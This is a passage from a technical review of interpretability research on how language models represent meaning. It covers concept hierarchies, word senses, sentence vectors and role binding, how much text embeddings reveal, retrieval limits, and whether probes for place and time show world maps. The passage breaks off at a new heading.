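A control by Park and colleagues partly answers this. They estimated each concept from its own random 70% of the words, so the sample for *bird* was no longer a subset of the sample for *animal*. If all word vectors are perpendicular and half of the parent's words belong to the child, the expected cosine is −0.24. They found about −0.2 with shuffled vectors, but the cosine stayed near zero with the real vectors. Words left out of the estimate also had the predicted dot product with their concept's vector, but not when the vectors were shuffled. The right angles alone are weak evidence, but these two results depend on the words' meanings.

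Whitening may also hide some relations. The LessWrong post found *joy* and *sadness* at right angles, although one would expect them to point in opposite directions. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) compared 28 semantic features in a model with human ratings and found that the features were substantially correlated with one another in both the model and the ratings. It concludes that mild departures from right angles reflect meaning rather than noise.

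### Deriving a tree from co-occurrence

In the symmetry theory of Karkada and colleagues, words lie on a line, a circle or a map, where the same shift applies to every word, as when each month moves one place forward. The theory does not produce hierarchies, because a tree has no such shift. One step from *animal* can lead to *organism*, *bird* or *fish*.

Andres Nava and Matthieu Wyart supplied a derivation in May 2026, in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. It uses swaps instead of shifts. In a regular tree, swapping two sibling branches leaves all distances unchanged. A contrast between the branches is a vector that gives the words in one branch positive numbers and their counterparts in the other the same numbers with a minus sign. When this vector is multiplied by M*, the contributions of each word and its counterpart cancel at any word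 outside both branches, because that word is equally far from each. The result is therefore another contrast between the same branches, and some of these contrasts are eigenvectors. If the entries of M* are positive and fall with distance, contrasts between taller branches have larger leading eigenvalues, which is why the broad divisions come first.

Andrew Saxe and colleagues derived a similar geometry in 2019 for networks that learn the properties of things. According to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026), Zhao and Thrampoulidis extended that result to next-token prediction.

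Nava and Wyart assume that co-occurrence depends on distance in WordNet, but they confirmed this only on average. Distance also doesn't show whether one category includes the other. *Bird* is two steps from both *fish* and *organism*, so the theory gives both pairs the same M*, although every bird is an organism and no bird is a fish. This difference can appear only in how the words relate to the rest of the vocabulary. For instance, *animal* is close to words in several branches, while *bird* is close mostly to words in one.

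The fit was also much weaker in the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B than in Gemma's output vectors. Park and colleagues' orthogonality results also concern only the output step and may not carry over to hidden states. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) found that concept directions computed from output vectors lie mainly where those vectors vary most, while directions computed from hidden states lie mainly where the hidden states vary least.

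### Hierarchies in the middle layers

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied hidden states directly, including those for names that span several tokens. For a prompt like "Osaka is part of", they used a linear map, Ws + b, to approximate how the model computes a later state for *Japan* from s, the state for *Osaka*. Running the map backwards from *Japan* gives a direction that the states for places in Japan should share.

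They trained a separate map for each level of five hierarchies: locations, research topics, people, organisations and organisms. They used only facts the model could already recall, and tested each map on branches left out of its training. For locations, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa. In Llama 3.1 8B, the direction with the largest dot product identified the correct parent in 52% of cases for research topics and up to 93% for organisations. Hierarchy is therefore linearly decodable within a domain. The maps worked best when restricted to about 150 to 250 dimensions, in models whose hidden states have roughly 3,000 to 5,000.

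The researchers also replaced one parent's direction with another's, for example changing "part of France" to "part of Germany" in the state for *Paris*. This made the new parent more probable than the old one in 35% to 67% of cases, depending on the domain. The replacement worked less well in Qwen3 14B, although parents could be decoded about as well in that model.

Sakata and colleagues trained a map in one domain and applied it in another. Decoding often remained fairly accurate, but the interventions became much less effective, and for some pairs of domains they almost never worked. The subspaces the maps read from also overlapped less between domains than within one. A map can therefore help identify parents in a new domain even if it doesn't capture the directions that affect the model's predictions there.

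Separate subspaces can still contain similar shapes. The researchers compared the clouds of parent directions using topological data analysis, which measures features such as clusters and loops without matching individual points. Distances between hierarchies were typically 0.3 to 2.5, compared with about 4.3 between a hierarchy and nouns from ordinary text. But the nouns' vectors were taken directly from the model, while the parent directions had been inverse-mapped, averaged and rescaled, which could account for some of the resemblance between hierarchies. Parent directions computed from shuffled labels would be a fairer comparison.

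### Words with several senses

Nava and Wyart left ambiguous words out of their analysis because a word like *bank* belongs in several places in the tree. A static vector has to combine them. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) describes a result by Sanjeev Arora and collaborators that the vector for *bank* is approximately a weighted average of the vectors its senses would have:

v_bank ≈ p_finance v_finance + p_river v_river + …

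where each p is the share of uses with that sense. Co-occurrence rates do average in exactly this way, but their logarithms don't. Suppose that 20% of uses refer to riverbanks, and that *river* occurs near these at 50 times the chance rate and near the others at half the chance rate. Overall, *river* occurs near *bank* at 10.4 times the chance rate, which is a PMI of 2.3. Averaging the PMIs of the two senses would give only 0.2. A rare sense can therefore leave a strong trace in the table, through the few words that are typical of it.

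A transformer's layers move the representation of *bank* in "central bank" away from that of *bank* in "river bank". *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) found that sparse autoencoder features distinguished word senses better from around the sixth layer, and best in the output of attention.

Representing the two uses of *bank* differently doesn't necessarily remove the other sense from each. In "The bank was muddy", the clue comes after *bank*, so a left-to-right model's state at *bank* must allow for both the financial and the river sense. Even when "river" comes before *bank*, some of the financial sense may remain, because training penalises it only if it makes later predictions worse. How much usually remains is unclear.

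The difference between a word's senses can also become harder to see in later layers. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, compared the senses of ambiguous words in GPT-2, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 32B. The hidden states differed most in the middle layers and then became more alike, but the next-word predictions differed most in the final layers. Replacing hidden states showed that the differences that remained in the late layers determined the output.

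Two states with high cosine similarity can lead to very different predictions, because a prediction can depend on a small part of the vector. For example, the states (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. If the only two options are *loan*, with output vector (0, 3), and *mud*, with output vector (0, −3), the first state gives *loan* a probability of 99.8% and the second gives it 0.2%. A search engine that compared the two states by cosine would treat them as nearly identical.

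## Sentence vectors and the combination of meanings

*Dog bites man* and *man bites dog* contain the same words, so averaging static word vectors gives both sentences the same vector, even though they describe different events. The meaning of a sentence depends on what its words mean and how the sentence combines them, a principle that linguists call compositionality.

Averages of word vectors still do well on many tests of sentence similarity. In 2017, Sanjeev Arora, Yingyu Liang and Tengyu Ma reported that a weighted average of static word vectors, with less weight on common words, beat recurrent networks on several such tests. This is probably because sentences with different meanings usually contain different words. A sentence about a dog and one about interest rates share almost no content words, so a search engine can tell them apart without representing who did what to whom. A good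 score on an ordinary similarity test is therefore weak evidence that a vector combines meanings.

### Pooling and the narrow cone

Pooling turns the hidden states of a sentence's tokens into a single vector. Researchers average the states, take the last one, or sometimes concatenate them by joining the states of the last few tokens end to end. Concatenation preserves the order of the tokens, but the resulting vectors are comparable only if they cover the same number of tokens. Embedding models, which many search engines use, have extra training that moves the vectors of texts with the same meaning closer together and those of other texts further apart.

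The cosine between two sentence vectors can mislead if all the vectors share a large component. They then lie in a narrow cone, as word2vec's vectors do, and researchers call them anisotropic. In 2019, Kawin Ethayarajh found that even two random words had a cosine close to 1 in GPT-2's last layer. Suppose every sentence vector consists of the same component of length 3 plus a perpendicular part of length 1 that is specific to the sentence. If θ is the angle between two sentences' specific parts, the cosine of the whole vectors is

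(9 + cos θ) / 10

Two unrelated sentences, whose specific parts are at right angles, have a cosine of 0.9. If the specific parts point in opposite directions, the cosine is still 0.8.

Subtracting the average vector removes the shared component and leaves cos θ. If a few directions dominate, one can remove those as well, or whiten the vectors, as Park and colleagues did with output vectors. Removing a dominant direction may discard meaning, and whitening amplifies weak directions that may be mostly noise. The extra training of embedding models also spreads the vectors out.

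In this example, the shared component doesn't change which sentences are most similar, because the cosine still rises with cos θ. A narrow cone mainly makes the size of a cosine hard to interpret. When a sentence's vector is closer to the wrong neighbour, the cause is often something other than the cone.

### Syntactic and semantic averages in DeepSeek-V3

Averaging can also isolate one kind of information. If many sentences share a grammatical pattern but have unrelated meanings, the average of their vectors should preserve the pattern and lose most of the meanings. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) applied this idea to DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion weights, using about 2,000 sentences of at most ten words.

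For each sentence, they collected others with the same sequence of part-of-speech tags. *The weary traveler stopped at an inn* and *A clever fox hid behind a bush*, for example, share a template: determiner, adjective, noun, past-tense verb, preposition, determiner, noun. The average vector of these other sentences is the syntactic centroid, S. The semantic centroid, T, is the average vector of the sentence's translations into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish. Neither average includes the sentence itself. To remove the syntactic centroid from a sentence vector X, they subtracted the part of X that lies along S:

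X − (X · S / ‖S‖²) S

They removed the semantic centroid in the same way, with T in place of S.

To measure syntactic similarity, they paired each sentence with one that had the same template but a different meaning. To measure semantic similarity, they paired it with an English paraphrase. They then checked whether sentences that were close together had partners that were also close together. If sentence 12 is closest to sentence 40, the partner of 12 should be close to the partner of 40. The score is 1 if the nearest neighbours always correspond and 0 if they correspond no better than chance. With 2,000 pairs, a score of 0.7 means the corresponding neighbour ranks about 300th on average, compared with about 1,000th by chance. Because the score depends only on the order of distances, adding the same component to every vector doesn't affect it.

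With concatenated tokens, syntactic similarity stayed above 0.7 in every layer. Averaging the tokens lowered it, but it stayed above 0.4. Semantic similarity was low in the early layers, high in the central ones, and fell again only at the very end. Averaging raised it, probably because paraphrases express the same content in a different order. Acevedo and colleagues found broadly similar results in two smaller models, although in Gemma 3 12B semantic similarity rose earlier and then dipped.

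Removing a sentence's own centroid eliminated much but not all of the corresponding similarity. As a control, the researchers removed the centroid of a different template or of an unrelated sentence. This usually reduced the similarity less, which suggests that the right centroid contains information specific to the sentence. With concatenated tokens, however, removing the wrong syntactic centroid also had a strong effect in the middle layers, and the researchers have no explanation for this.

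When Acevedo and colleagues removed the semantic centroid, syntactic similarity hardly changed, and removing an unrelated semantic centroid had about the same small effect. Removing the syntactic centroid clearly lowered semantic similarity, especially in the central layers. They conclude that meaning depends more on syntax than syntax does on meaning. They suggest that removing syntax also removes information about how nouns and verbs are arranged, which the meaning depends on.

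But their second set of tests doesn't show this asymmetry. One test used a linear classifier to identify the sentence's template. The other checked whether the correct paraphrase was among the three with the highest cosine. These are the results at the best layer in each case:

| Centroid removed | Correct template | Paraphrase in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% |
| Semantic | 85% | 66% |
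| Semantic, from another sentence | 85% | 83% |
| Syntactic | 10% | 90% |
| Syntactic, from another template | 81% | 85% |

Here, removing syntax made paraphrases easier to find, plausibly because unrelated sentences with the same template can be mistaken for paraphrases, and removing the template makes them less similar. The neighbour score may instead have benefited from grammatical features that survive paraphrasing, such as tense. The two kinds of information are at least partly separable, but which depends more on the other seems to vary with the measure.

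A part-of-speech template also only approximates syntax. *I ate the mango with a spoon* has the same template as *I liked the twist in the plot*, but *with a spoon* modifies *ate* and *in the plot* modifies *the twist*. Acevedo and colleagues checked examples of every template by hand and found that most templates had a single structure in practice. Templates can also separate sentences with the same structure, such as *the dog barks* and *the dogs bark*, because the tags distinguish singular from plural. The experiment therefore shows that the order of word classes is linearly represented, but it doesn't test for the syntax trees that researchers look for with structural probes.

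The semantic tests are also easy. The 2,000 sentences cover many topics, so the topic is often enough to identify a paraphrase, and the tests don't include versions of the sentences with subject and object swapped. The two centroids together account for at most about 40% of a vector's squared length, so most of the vector remains unexplained.

### Binding words to roles

A vector that distinguishes the two sentences about the dog must record which word has which role. Tensor product representations, which Paul Smolensky introduced in 1990, do this with a separate vector for each role. They bind a word, called the filler, to its role by multiplying every number in the word's vector by every number in the role's vector, which gives a table of products. The sum of these tables represents the sentence.

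Take *dog* = (2, 1) and *man* = (1, 3) as fillers, and subject = (1, 0) and object = (1, 1) as roles. Leaving out the verb, *dog bites man* has these tables:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| *dog* as subject, row 1 | 2 | 0 |
| *dog* as subject, row 2 | 1 | 0 |
| *man* as object, row 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *man* as object, row 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Sum, row 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Sum, row 2 | 4 | 3 |

For *man bites dog*, the rows of the sum are (3, 2) and (4, 1). The first column is *dog* plus *man*, so it is the same in both sentences, and the second column shows who bit whom.

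The subject can be recovered using a vector whose dot product is 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role. Here, (1, −1) works. Its dot products with the two rows for *dog bites man* are 3 − 1 = 2 and 4 − 3 = 1, which are the components of *dog*. For *man bites dog* they are 1 and 3, the components of *man*. This step, called unbinding, recovers every filler exactly if no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

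Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested whether trained models build sentence vectors this way. They used sentences of the form *the actor will see the chef*, with 77 occupations and five verbs, and approximated each model's vector h by

h ≈ W vec(Σ f_i ⊗ r_i) + b

where f_i ⊗ r_i is the table for one word and its role, and vec writes the summed table as a single list. The language model stayed frozen while training adjusted the fillers, the roles, W and b to reduce the squared error. The approximation explained over 90% of the variance in three embedding models. In three ordinary language models, where they used the hidden state at the full stop, it explained over 60%.

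If the approximation is good, analogies between sentences follow. Replacing *actor* with *linguist* as the subject changes the vector by

W vec((f_linguist − f_actor) ⊗ r_subject)

which doesn't depend on the verb or the object. The step is therefore the same in every sentence, and sentences form parallelograms just as words do. In the embedding model ModernBERT, the steps for a given change of subject had an average cosine of 0.89 with one another. Steps between word vectors are usually much less parallel. Zhang and McCoy also calculated the steps from their formula instead of from other sentences. These calculated steps solved analogies at least as well as the usual arithmetic, even though the test allowed the input sentences as answers.

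Linear probes and sparse autoencoders also follow from the formula. To build a probe for the subject, the researchers approximately reversed W, unbound the subject role and compared the result with each filler. These steps are all linear, so they combine into a single weight matrix that needs no training on labelled examples. The constructed probes largely matched the accuracy of trained ones. In small networks that copied or reversed sequences of six numbers, both kinds of probe did poorly at the same positions.

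The results support tensor products less directly than they seem to. Deriving the analogies requires only that each word in each position contribute its own vector to a sum. In a tensor product, *chef* as subject and *chef* as object must also share a filler. But if the filler vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are words, this sharing does not constrain the fit, because W can assign an unrelated vector to every combination of word and role. A smaller experiment provides better evidence. Zhang and McCoy left some combinations out of the training data, and the formula still approximated them.

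The subject is always the second word in these sentences, so a role could be either a grammatical function or a position. Using active and passive sentences together would distinguish the two. Karkada and colleagues derived the arrangement of static word vectors from the statistics of text, but nobody has done the same for the arrangement this formula describes.

### Shared words and different meanings

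A sentence vector can record roles and still depend mostly on which words the sentence contains. Suppose the subject role is (1, 0.1) and the object role is (1, −0.1), with the same fillers as before. Unbinding still recovers both words exactly, so a probe would identify every subject correctly. But the cosine between *dog bites man* and *man bites dog* is now 0.996, which barely reflects the change in roles.

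Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested whether distances between sentence vectors reflect meaning or wording. Each test item has three sentences, such as these:

- Original: *A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake.*
- Paraphrase: *The child looks at a cupcake while holding a spoon.*
- Distractor: *A child looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake.*

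A model passes if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. A model that ranked the three distances at random would pass a third of the time.

The researchers tested every layer of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models, along with two embedding models. Shared words caused errors at all depths, though fewer in the later layers. Averaging the hidden states usually worked better than taking the last one. The embedding models were almost perfect on an easier set in which the distractor names a different person or place. On the harder set, they did best when the distractor changed the main object and did poorly when it changed only an attribute or a relation.

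The errors also affect the evaluation of summaries. BERTScore compares two texts using the hidden states of their tokens. Rizwan and colleagues gave it real summaries and decoys that shared much of the wording without summarising the document. The decoy scored at least as high as the real summary in 64% of cases. With BARTScore, which uses a model's probabilities instead, this happened in 20% of cases.

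Next-token training may encourage models to rely on wording, because wording predicts so much of the text that follows. The training objective also has no term for the distance between sentence vectors, so it doesn't directly reward placing paraphrases close together. Embedding models get extra training that does reward this, so the missing term doesn't explain their errors. Their extra training may include too few pairs of sentences that use the same words but differ in meaning.

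Rizwan and colleagues also found that the middle layers did worst on their test and on several standard semantic tasks. This seems to contradict the semantic peak that Acevedo and colleagues found in DeepSeek-V3's central layers. Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of models, since both studies found a dip in Gemma 3. The tests also differ. A layer that represents topics well would score highly in a comparison of unrelated sentences but could still fail on the spoon and cupcake example.

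### Merging the pieces of a word

If a model combines the pieces of a word or phrase into one unit at some layer, replacing their separate hidden states with a single pooled vector should do little harm from that layer on. Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?*, tried this on eight models. One task was to name a word from its definition, and they tested only items that the unchanged model got right. These are the losses in accuracy, in percentage points, after merging the pieces of each word:

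| Model | Average, near the first layer | Average, three quarters through | Last piece, near the first layer | Last piece, three quarters through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 9 | 3 | 23 | 6 |
| Qwen 3B | 12 | 4 | 15 | 5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25 | 3 | 100 | 60 |
| Gemma 2B | 24 | 31 | 98 | 63 |

Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that models combine words and phrases across many layers, without forming stable ones at any particular layer. They argue that next-token training encourages models to keep information in separate tokens for as long as possible. They also report that larger models are more fragile, but the evidence is mixed. Qwen 3B lost more than Qwen 1.5B, while Llama 3 8B lost less than the 3B version.

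Pooling also creates inputs of a kind that the later layers never received in training, which could cause errors regardless of how the model combines meanings. To rule this out, the researchers merged random groups of tokens instead. A quarter of the way through a fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, accuracy was 92% after merging the tokens of each word and 37% after merging random groups. Word boundaries clearly matter, but this result suggests that the pieces of a word already belong together to some extent.

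In another control, the researchers kept the original number of tokens by repeating each pooled vector, and accuracy in the same model fell to 10%. The repeated vectors contain the same information as the single ones, so the extra loss must come from how the model handles the repetition. Some of the loss from ordinary pooling could also come from unfamiliar inputs. The experiment shows that models depend on the separate states of a word's pieces, but it is weaker evidence that they fail to combine the meanings.

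### How much text a vector holds

Researchers can also find out what a sentence vector contains by reconstructing the sentence from it. Vec2text, a method from 2023, uses one model to guess the text from its vector. It then computes the vector of the guess, and a second model revises the guess using the difference between the two vectors. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) reports that the best version in 2023 recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly.

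Elaasar and Lopes applied the method to newer embedding models, using texts of 60 to 80 characters and at most five revisions. From OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, it recovered 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of health-related ones exactly, ignoring case. From the older GTR-base, it recovered 11.1% and 14.8%, respectively. These figures are minimums, since a better method might recover more.

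Hidden states not trained to represent a whole text also contain much of its wording. *Rep2Text* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) trained an adapter that converts a model's hidden state at the last token into input for a second language model, which writes out the text. For 16-token Wikipedia passages, this method recovered about half of the words. The share fell from about 60% for 8-token passages to 36% for 64-token ones, but the topic was preserved better. In one case, a list of films submitted to the 37th Academy Awards became a list for the 80th, and 18 films became 14. When the researchers paired each hidden state with an unrelated text during training, recovery dropped sharply, so the original results didn't come just from the second model writing typical Wikipedia sentences.

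A language model can often guess the order of a sentence from its words, so exact recovery does not prove that the vector records word order. If a vector contained only *dog*, *bites* and *man*, an inverter that favoured the more common sentence would be right most of the time. A better test would be to reconstruct pairs like the sentences about the spoon and the cupcake, and count how often each word ends up in the right role.

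A vector is rarely too small to represent a short text. *Memory Tokens* (2025) describes optimising one input vector for a particular text until an unchanged language model reproduces that text word for word. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) reports that a single vector can hold 1,568 tokens. An encoder, however, has to produce a vector for any text in one pass, without this kind of optimisation, and need not preserve every word. Vectors from ordinary embedding models also seem to have more dimensions than they need. *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* (2026) cites findings that removing a random half of the dimensions lowers performance by less than 10%, and that performance falls steeply only after about 90% are removed.

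### Searching with one vector per text

Dimensions matter more when a search engine must rank many texts by their dot products with a query. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, consider n documents, each with a vector of length 1. For every possible set of k documents, there must be a query that scores all of them above the rest by at least 2γ. Two queries for different sets must rank some pair of documents in opposite orders, so their vectors have to be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the query vectors therefore don't overlap, and all of them fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes in d dimensions gives

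(number of sets of k documents) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

With γ = 0.1 and a million documents, an embedding needs at least 425 dimensions to retrieve every possible set of 100 documents, and at least 3,296 to retrieve every possible set of 1,000. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 dimensions.

Weller and colleagues also built a test called LIMIT, with queries such as "Who likes apples?" and 50,000 short descriptions of people and their tastes. Two descriptions answer each query. Leading embedding models struggled to place even 20% of the correct descriptions among their top 100 results, while a standard keyword search placed almost all of them there.

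The bound doesn't explain this failure. In a version with only 46 descriptions, 12 dimensions were enough when the researchers adjusted the vectors directly, but the best embedding model found fewer than 60% of the correct descriptions in its top two results. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on such data learn the training queries but fail on new ones, even where a suitable arrangement of vectors exists. The evidence on fine-tuning is mixed, however. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) cites other work in which fine-tuning closed much of the gap.

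They also prove that using one vector per text limits how well some queries that combine conditions can be answered. A shopper might want a jacket that is blue or green, and wool or cotton, and so on for m conditions. For a family of such queries, the number of dimensions needed to rank every suitable product above every unsuitable one grows exponentially with m. If each text has several vectors, the total size grows only polynomially, at most in proportion to m⁶. The query then has one vector per condition, and each is matched with the product's most similar vector. A product that fails one condition loses that part of the score, however well it meets the others.

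In a shopping test based on this construction, models with several vectors per text did about twice as well as single-vector models, even after fine-tuning. The proof applies only to ranking by dot product, so it doesn't limit what a vector can contain or what a transformer's nonlinear layers can compute from it.

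## Facts about the world, inner states and reference

Lyon lies at 45.8 degrees north. If a linear probe can predict this latitude from a model's hidden state for *Lyon*, the state correlates with a fact about the world. A stronger claim is that the model has an organised map, with Lyon between Paris and Marseille and thousands of other places in the right relation to each other. Whether the word *Lyon* refers to the city when the model produces it is a separate question, since a person can refer to Lyon without knowing where it is, and a system could arrange places correctly even if its words referred to nothing.

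### Coordinates and dates in Llama 2

The best-known evidence for such maps comes from Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They ran the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures through Llama 2, along with four other sets of names, titles and headlines. They then trained linear probes to predict each item's coordinates or date from the hidden state at its last token. They scored the probes on new items by R², which is 1 minus the unexplained share of the variance. Guessing the average for every item scores 0, and worse predictions score below 0.

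| Items | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| News headlines (publication date) | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Nonlinear probes improved the score for world places by at most 0.02, and asking the model for a place's location made little difference. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that language models learn more than "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" and have the basic ingredients of a world model.

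They also raised an objection to their own result. Suppose a model has a separate feature for each country, so that places in Norway are (1, 0, 0), places in Spain (0, 1, 0) and places in Kenya (0, 0, 1). A probe with the weights 64, 40 and 0 would predict latitude well. But the three vectors are all equally far apart, so nothing in the model puts Spain between Norway and Kenya, and the probe would have learned that order from its training labels.

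To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when training the probe. For each target place, they measured error as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to the target's true position than the target's own predicted position was. For Llama 2 70B, this error rose from 7% to 16% when the target's country was missing from the training data, compared with 50% for random predictions. The probe tended to put a missing country in the right direction but at the wrong position. They call this weak evidence for a map, because the model might instead have features for larger regions.

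Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, used far less supervision. They took the vectors of two pairs of places at opposite extremes, added the differences within the pairs, and ranked other well-known places by their cosine with the resulting direction. With one of Google's embedding models, the cosine correlated at 0.80 with latitude and, using other pairs, at 0.94 with longitude. Some of this order must already be in the vectors, because four places can't supply a coordinate for every country, and most places would score zero if each country had its own perpendicular feature.

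The same method put US presidential speeches from 1988 to 2019 in roughly chronological order. On daily news, it could order dates between its reference points but not reliably beyond them. Feuerstein and colleagues suggest that the direction reflects gradual changes in what the news is about rather than a universal axis of time. They did not try their method on static word vectors, so their results don't show whether a modern language model is needed to recover the order.

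### The same test with static word vectors

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, made that comparison for Gurnee and Tegmark's places and historical figures. Names of places in one region appear in text with similar words for languages, food and weather, and names of people from one century appear with similar events and vocabulary. A probe might therefore succeed because of these shared contexts. Barenholtz replaced each hidden state with the average of the static vectors for the words in the name. R² was 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, depending on the vectors. So a probe can reach more than half of Llama 2's score without any network processing the name.

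Averages of word vectors can't distinguish Georgia the country from Georgia the state. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own static vector, trained to predict the words around links to that article and the articles connected to it by links. These are the results for items that have such a vector:

| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | R², year of death | Median error |
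|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec words, averaged | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

Barenholtz concludes that the article vectors match Pythia on coordinates and Llama 2 on year of death. R² overstates the match with Pythia, because Pythia's median error is half that of the article vectors. R² depends heavily on the largest errors, so two probes can have the same R² even if one is much more precise for a typical place.

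Barenholtz points out that the comparison also favours the article vectors in two ways. A researcher has already matched each vector to the place or person the name stands for, while a transformer has to work this out. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, as do the datasets. Barenholtz treats them as proof that fixed word associations can support most of the probe's performance once the right entity has been identified, not as a fair competitor to a transformer.

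### Country labels or a blurred map

A probe can score well on geography with only country-level information. Barenholtz calculated the score of a predictor that is given only the country a place is in and always guesses that country's average position. On the main test set, its R² was 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, well above Llama 2's 0.88 for each. For historical figures, a predictor given only the century of death had an R² that rounded to 1.00. Ordering places correctly within a country, or people within a century, therefore hardly raises these scores.

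Barenholtz measured that ordering separately by subtracting each country's or century's average from both the predictions and the true values, then correlating the remainders. Within countries, the correlation for latitude was 0.35 for Llama 2 and 0.06 for GloVe. Within centuries, the correlation was at most 0.12 for any representation on the main test set. Barenholtz infers that the transformers do better mostly because they sort items into the right country or century, which richer word associations could also do.

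Low correlations within groups don't necessarily mean that a model represents only the groups, though. A real timeline would also produce them if it were blurred enough. Suppose the errors are equally large everywhere and unrelated to the groups, and let w be the share of the variance that lies within groups. The expected correlation within groups is then

r = √( R²w / (R²w + 1 − R²) )

In Barenholtz's data, w is 0.004 for year of death by century and 0.04 for latitude by country. The formula gives these values:

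| | R² | Expected r from even blurring | Observed r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of death, GloVe | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Year of death, Pythia 2.8B | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Year of death, Llama 2 7B | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Latitude, GloVe | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Latitude, Pythia 2.8B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Latitude, Llama 2 7B | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.35 |

An evenly blurred timeline would produce the same results for year of death, so these results give no reason to prefer the idea that models represent only centuries. For places, all three representations order items within countries less well than an evenly blurred map would, so Barenholtz's emphasis on country membership is justified there.

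Another of Barenholtz's tests removed everything in Llama 2's hidden states that a linear map could predict from the country label. A newly trained probe then ordered places within countries with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The ordinary probe mostly misses this information, presumably because using it would barely improve the probe's fit. Also removing what static vectors could predict lowered the correlations only to 0.46 and 0.39. This is the study's best evidence that a transformer has geographic detail that averaged word vectors lack.

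Barenholtz also left out whole continents, and every representation then did worse than guessing the average position of the missing continents' places. Llama 2 had an R² of −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, and the article vectors had −0.03 and −0.68. When whole periods of history were left out instead, the two transformers kept a small advantage over the static vectors. R² was 0.19 for Llama 2 and 0.11 for Pythia, and below zero for all the static vectors that Barenholtz tested.

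This rules out a map on which one direction is latitude and another is longitude everywhere, but not a map in other coordinates, such as the waves in the theory of Karkada and colleagues. A linear probe can recover latitude or longitude from waves within the range of its training data, but it becomes inaccurate outside that range. A model could therefore arrange all the continents sensibly and still fail this test.

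### Maps made from word statistics

Barenholtz looked for words whose similarity to place names changes with location, to find out what information a probe on static vectors might use. Names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as *learnt* and *organising*, names of western places to American universities such as *purdue*, and names of southern places to *dengue*. Place names' similarity to a single word had a correlation of up to 0.45 with latitude or longitude.

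On one reading, British spelling is a fact about publishing and former colonies rather than geography, and a probe that adds up many such clues has learned where places are only because researchers gave it the coordinates. On this view, Gurnee and Tegmark's distinction between superficial statistics and a model of the world still stands, and their evidence supports the first.

On the other reading, a representation can be a map even if it comes only from word statistics. Someone could draw a rough map of a country without surveying it, using the number of phone calls between its towns, since people call nearby towns more often. Text may allow the same thing if the names of places appear together less often the farther apart the places are, as Karkada and colleagues assume for the American states. The static vectors would then also contain a rough map, and their success would show how a language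 model could acquire one.

The second reading seems right about what a map is, because the source of an arrangement doesn't determine whether it matches the world. But it doesn't establish that the models have a good map. To show that, the distances between the vectors for places would have to match real distances before a probe is fitted to any coordinates. Feuerstein and colleagues come closest to this test with their two pairs of places, and their result supports at least a coarse arrangement. Barenholtz does refute the inference that accurate decoding implies something beyond word statistics.

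Barenholtz suggests testing items whose described location conflicts with their name. For example, a story could put an invented town called New Stockholm in southern Chile. The average of the name's word vectors would still point towards Sweden. If the model's hidden state pointed towards Chile instead, the model would have used the story to place the town. Nobody has run Barenholtz's comparison on a model larger than Llama 2 7B, which is small and old by current standards. Larger models may have more detailed maps.

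### Pain and emotion

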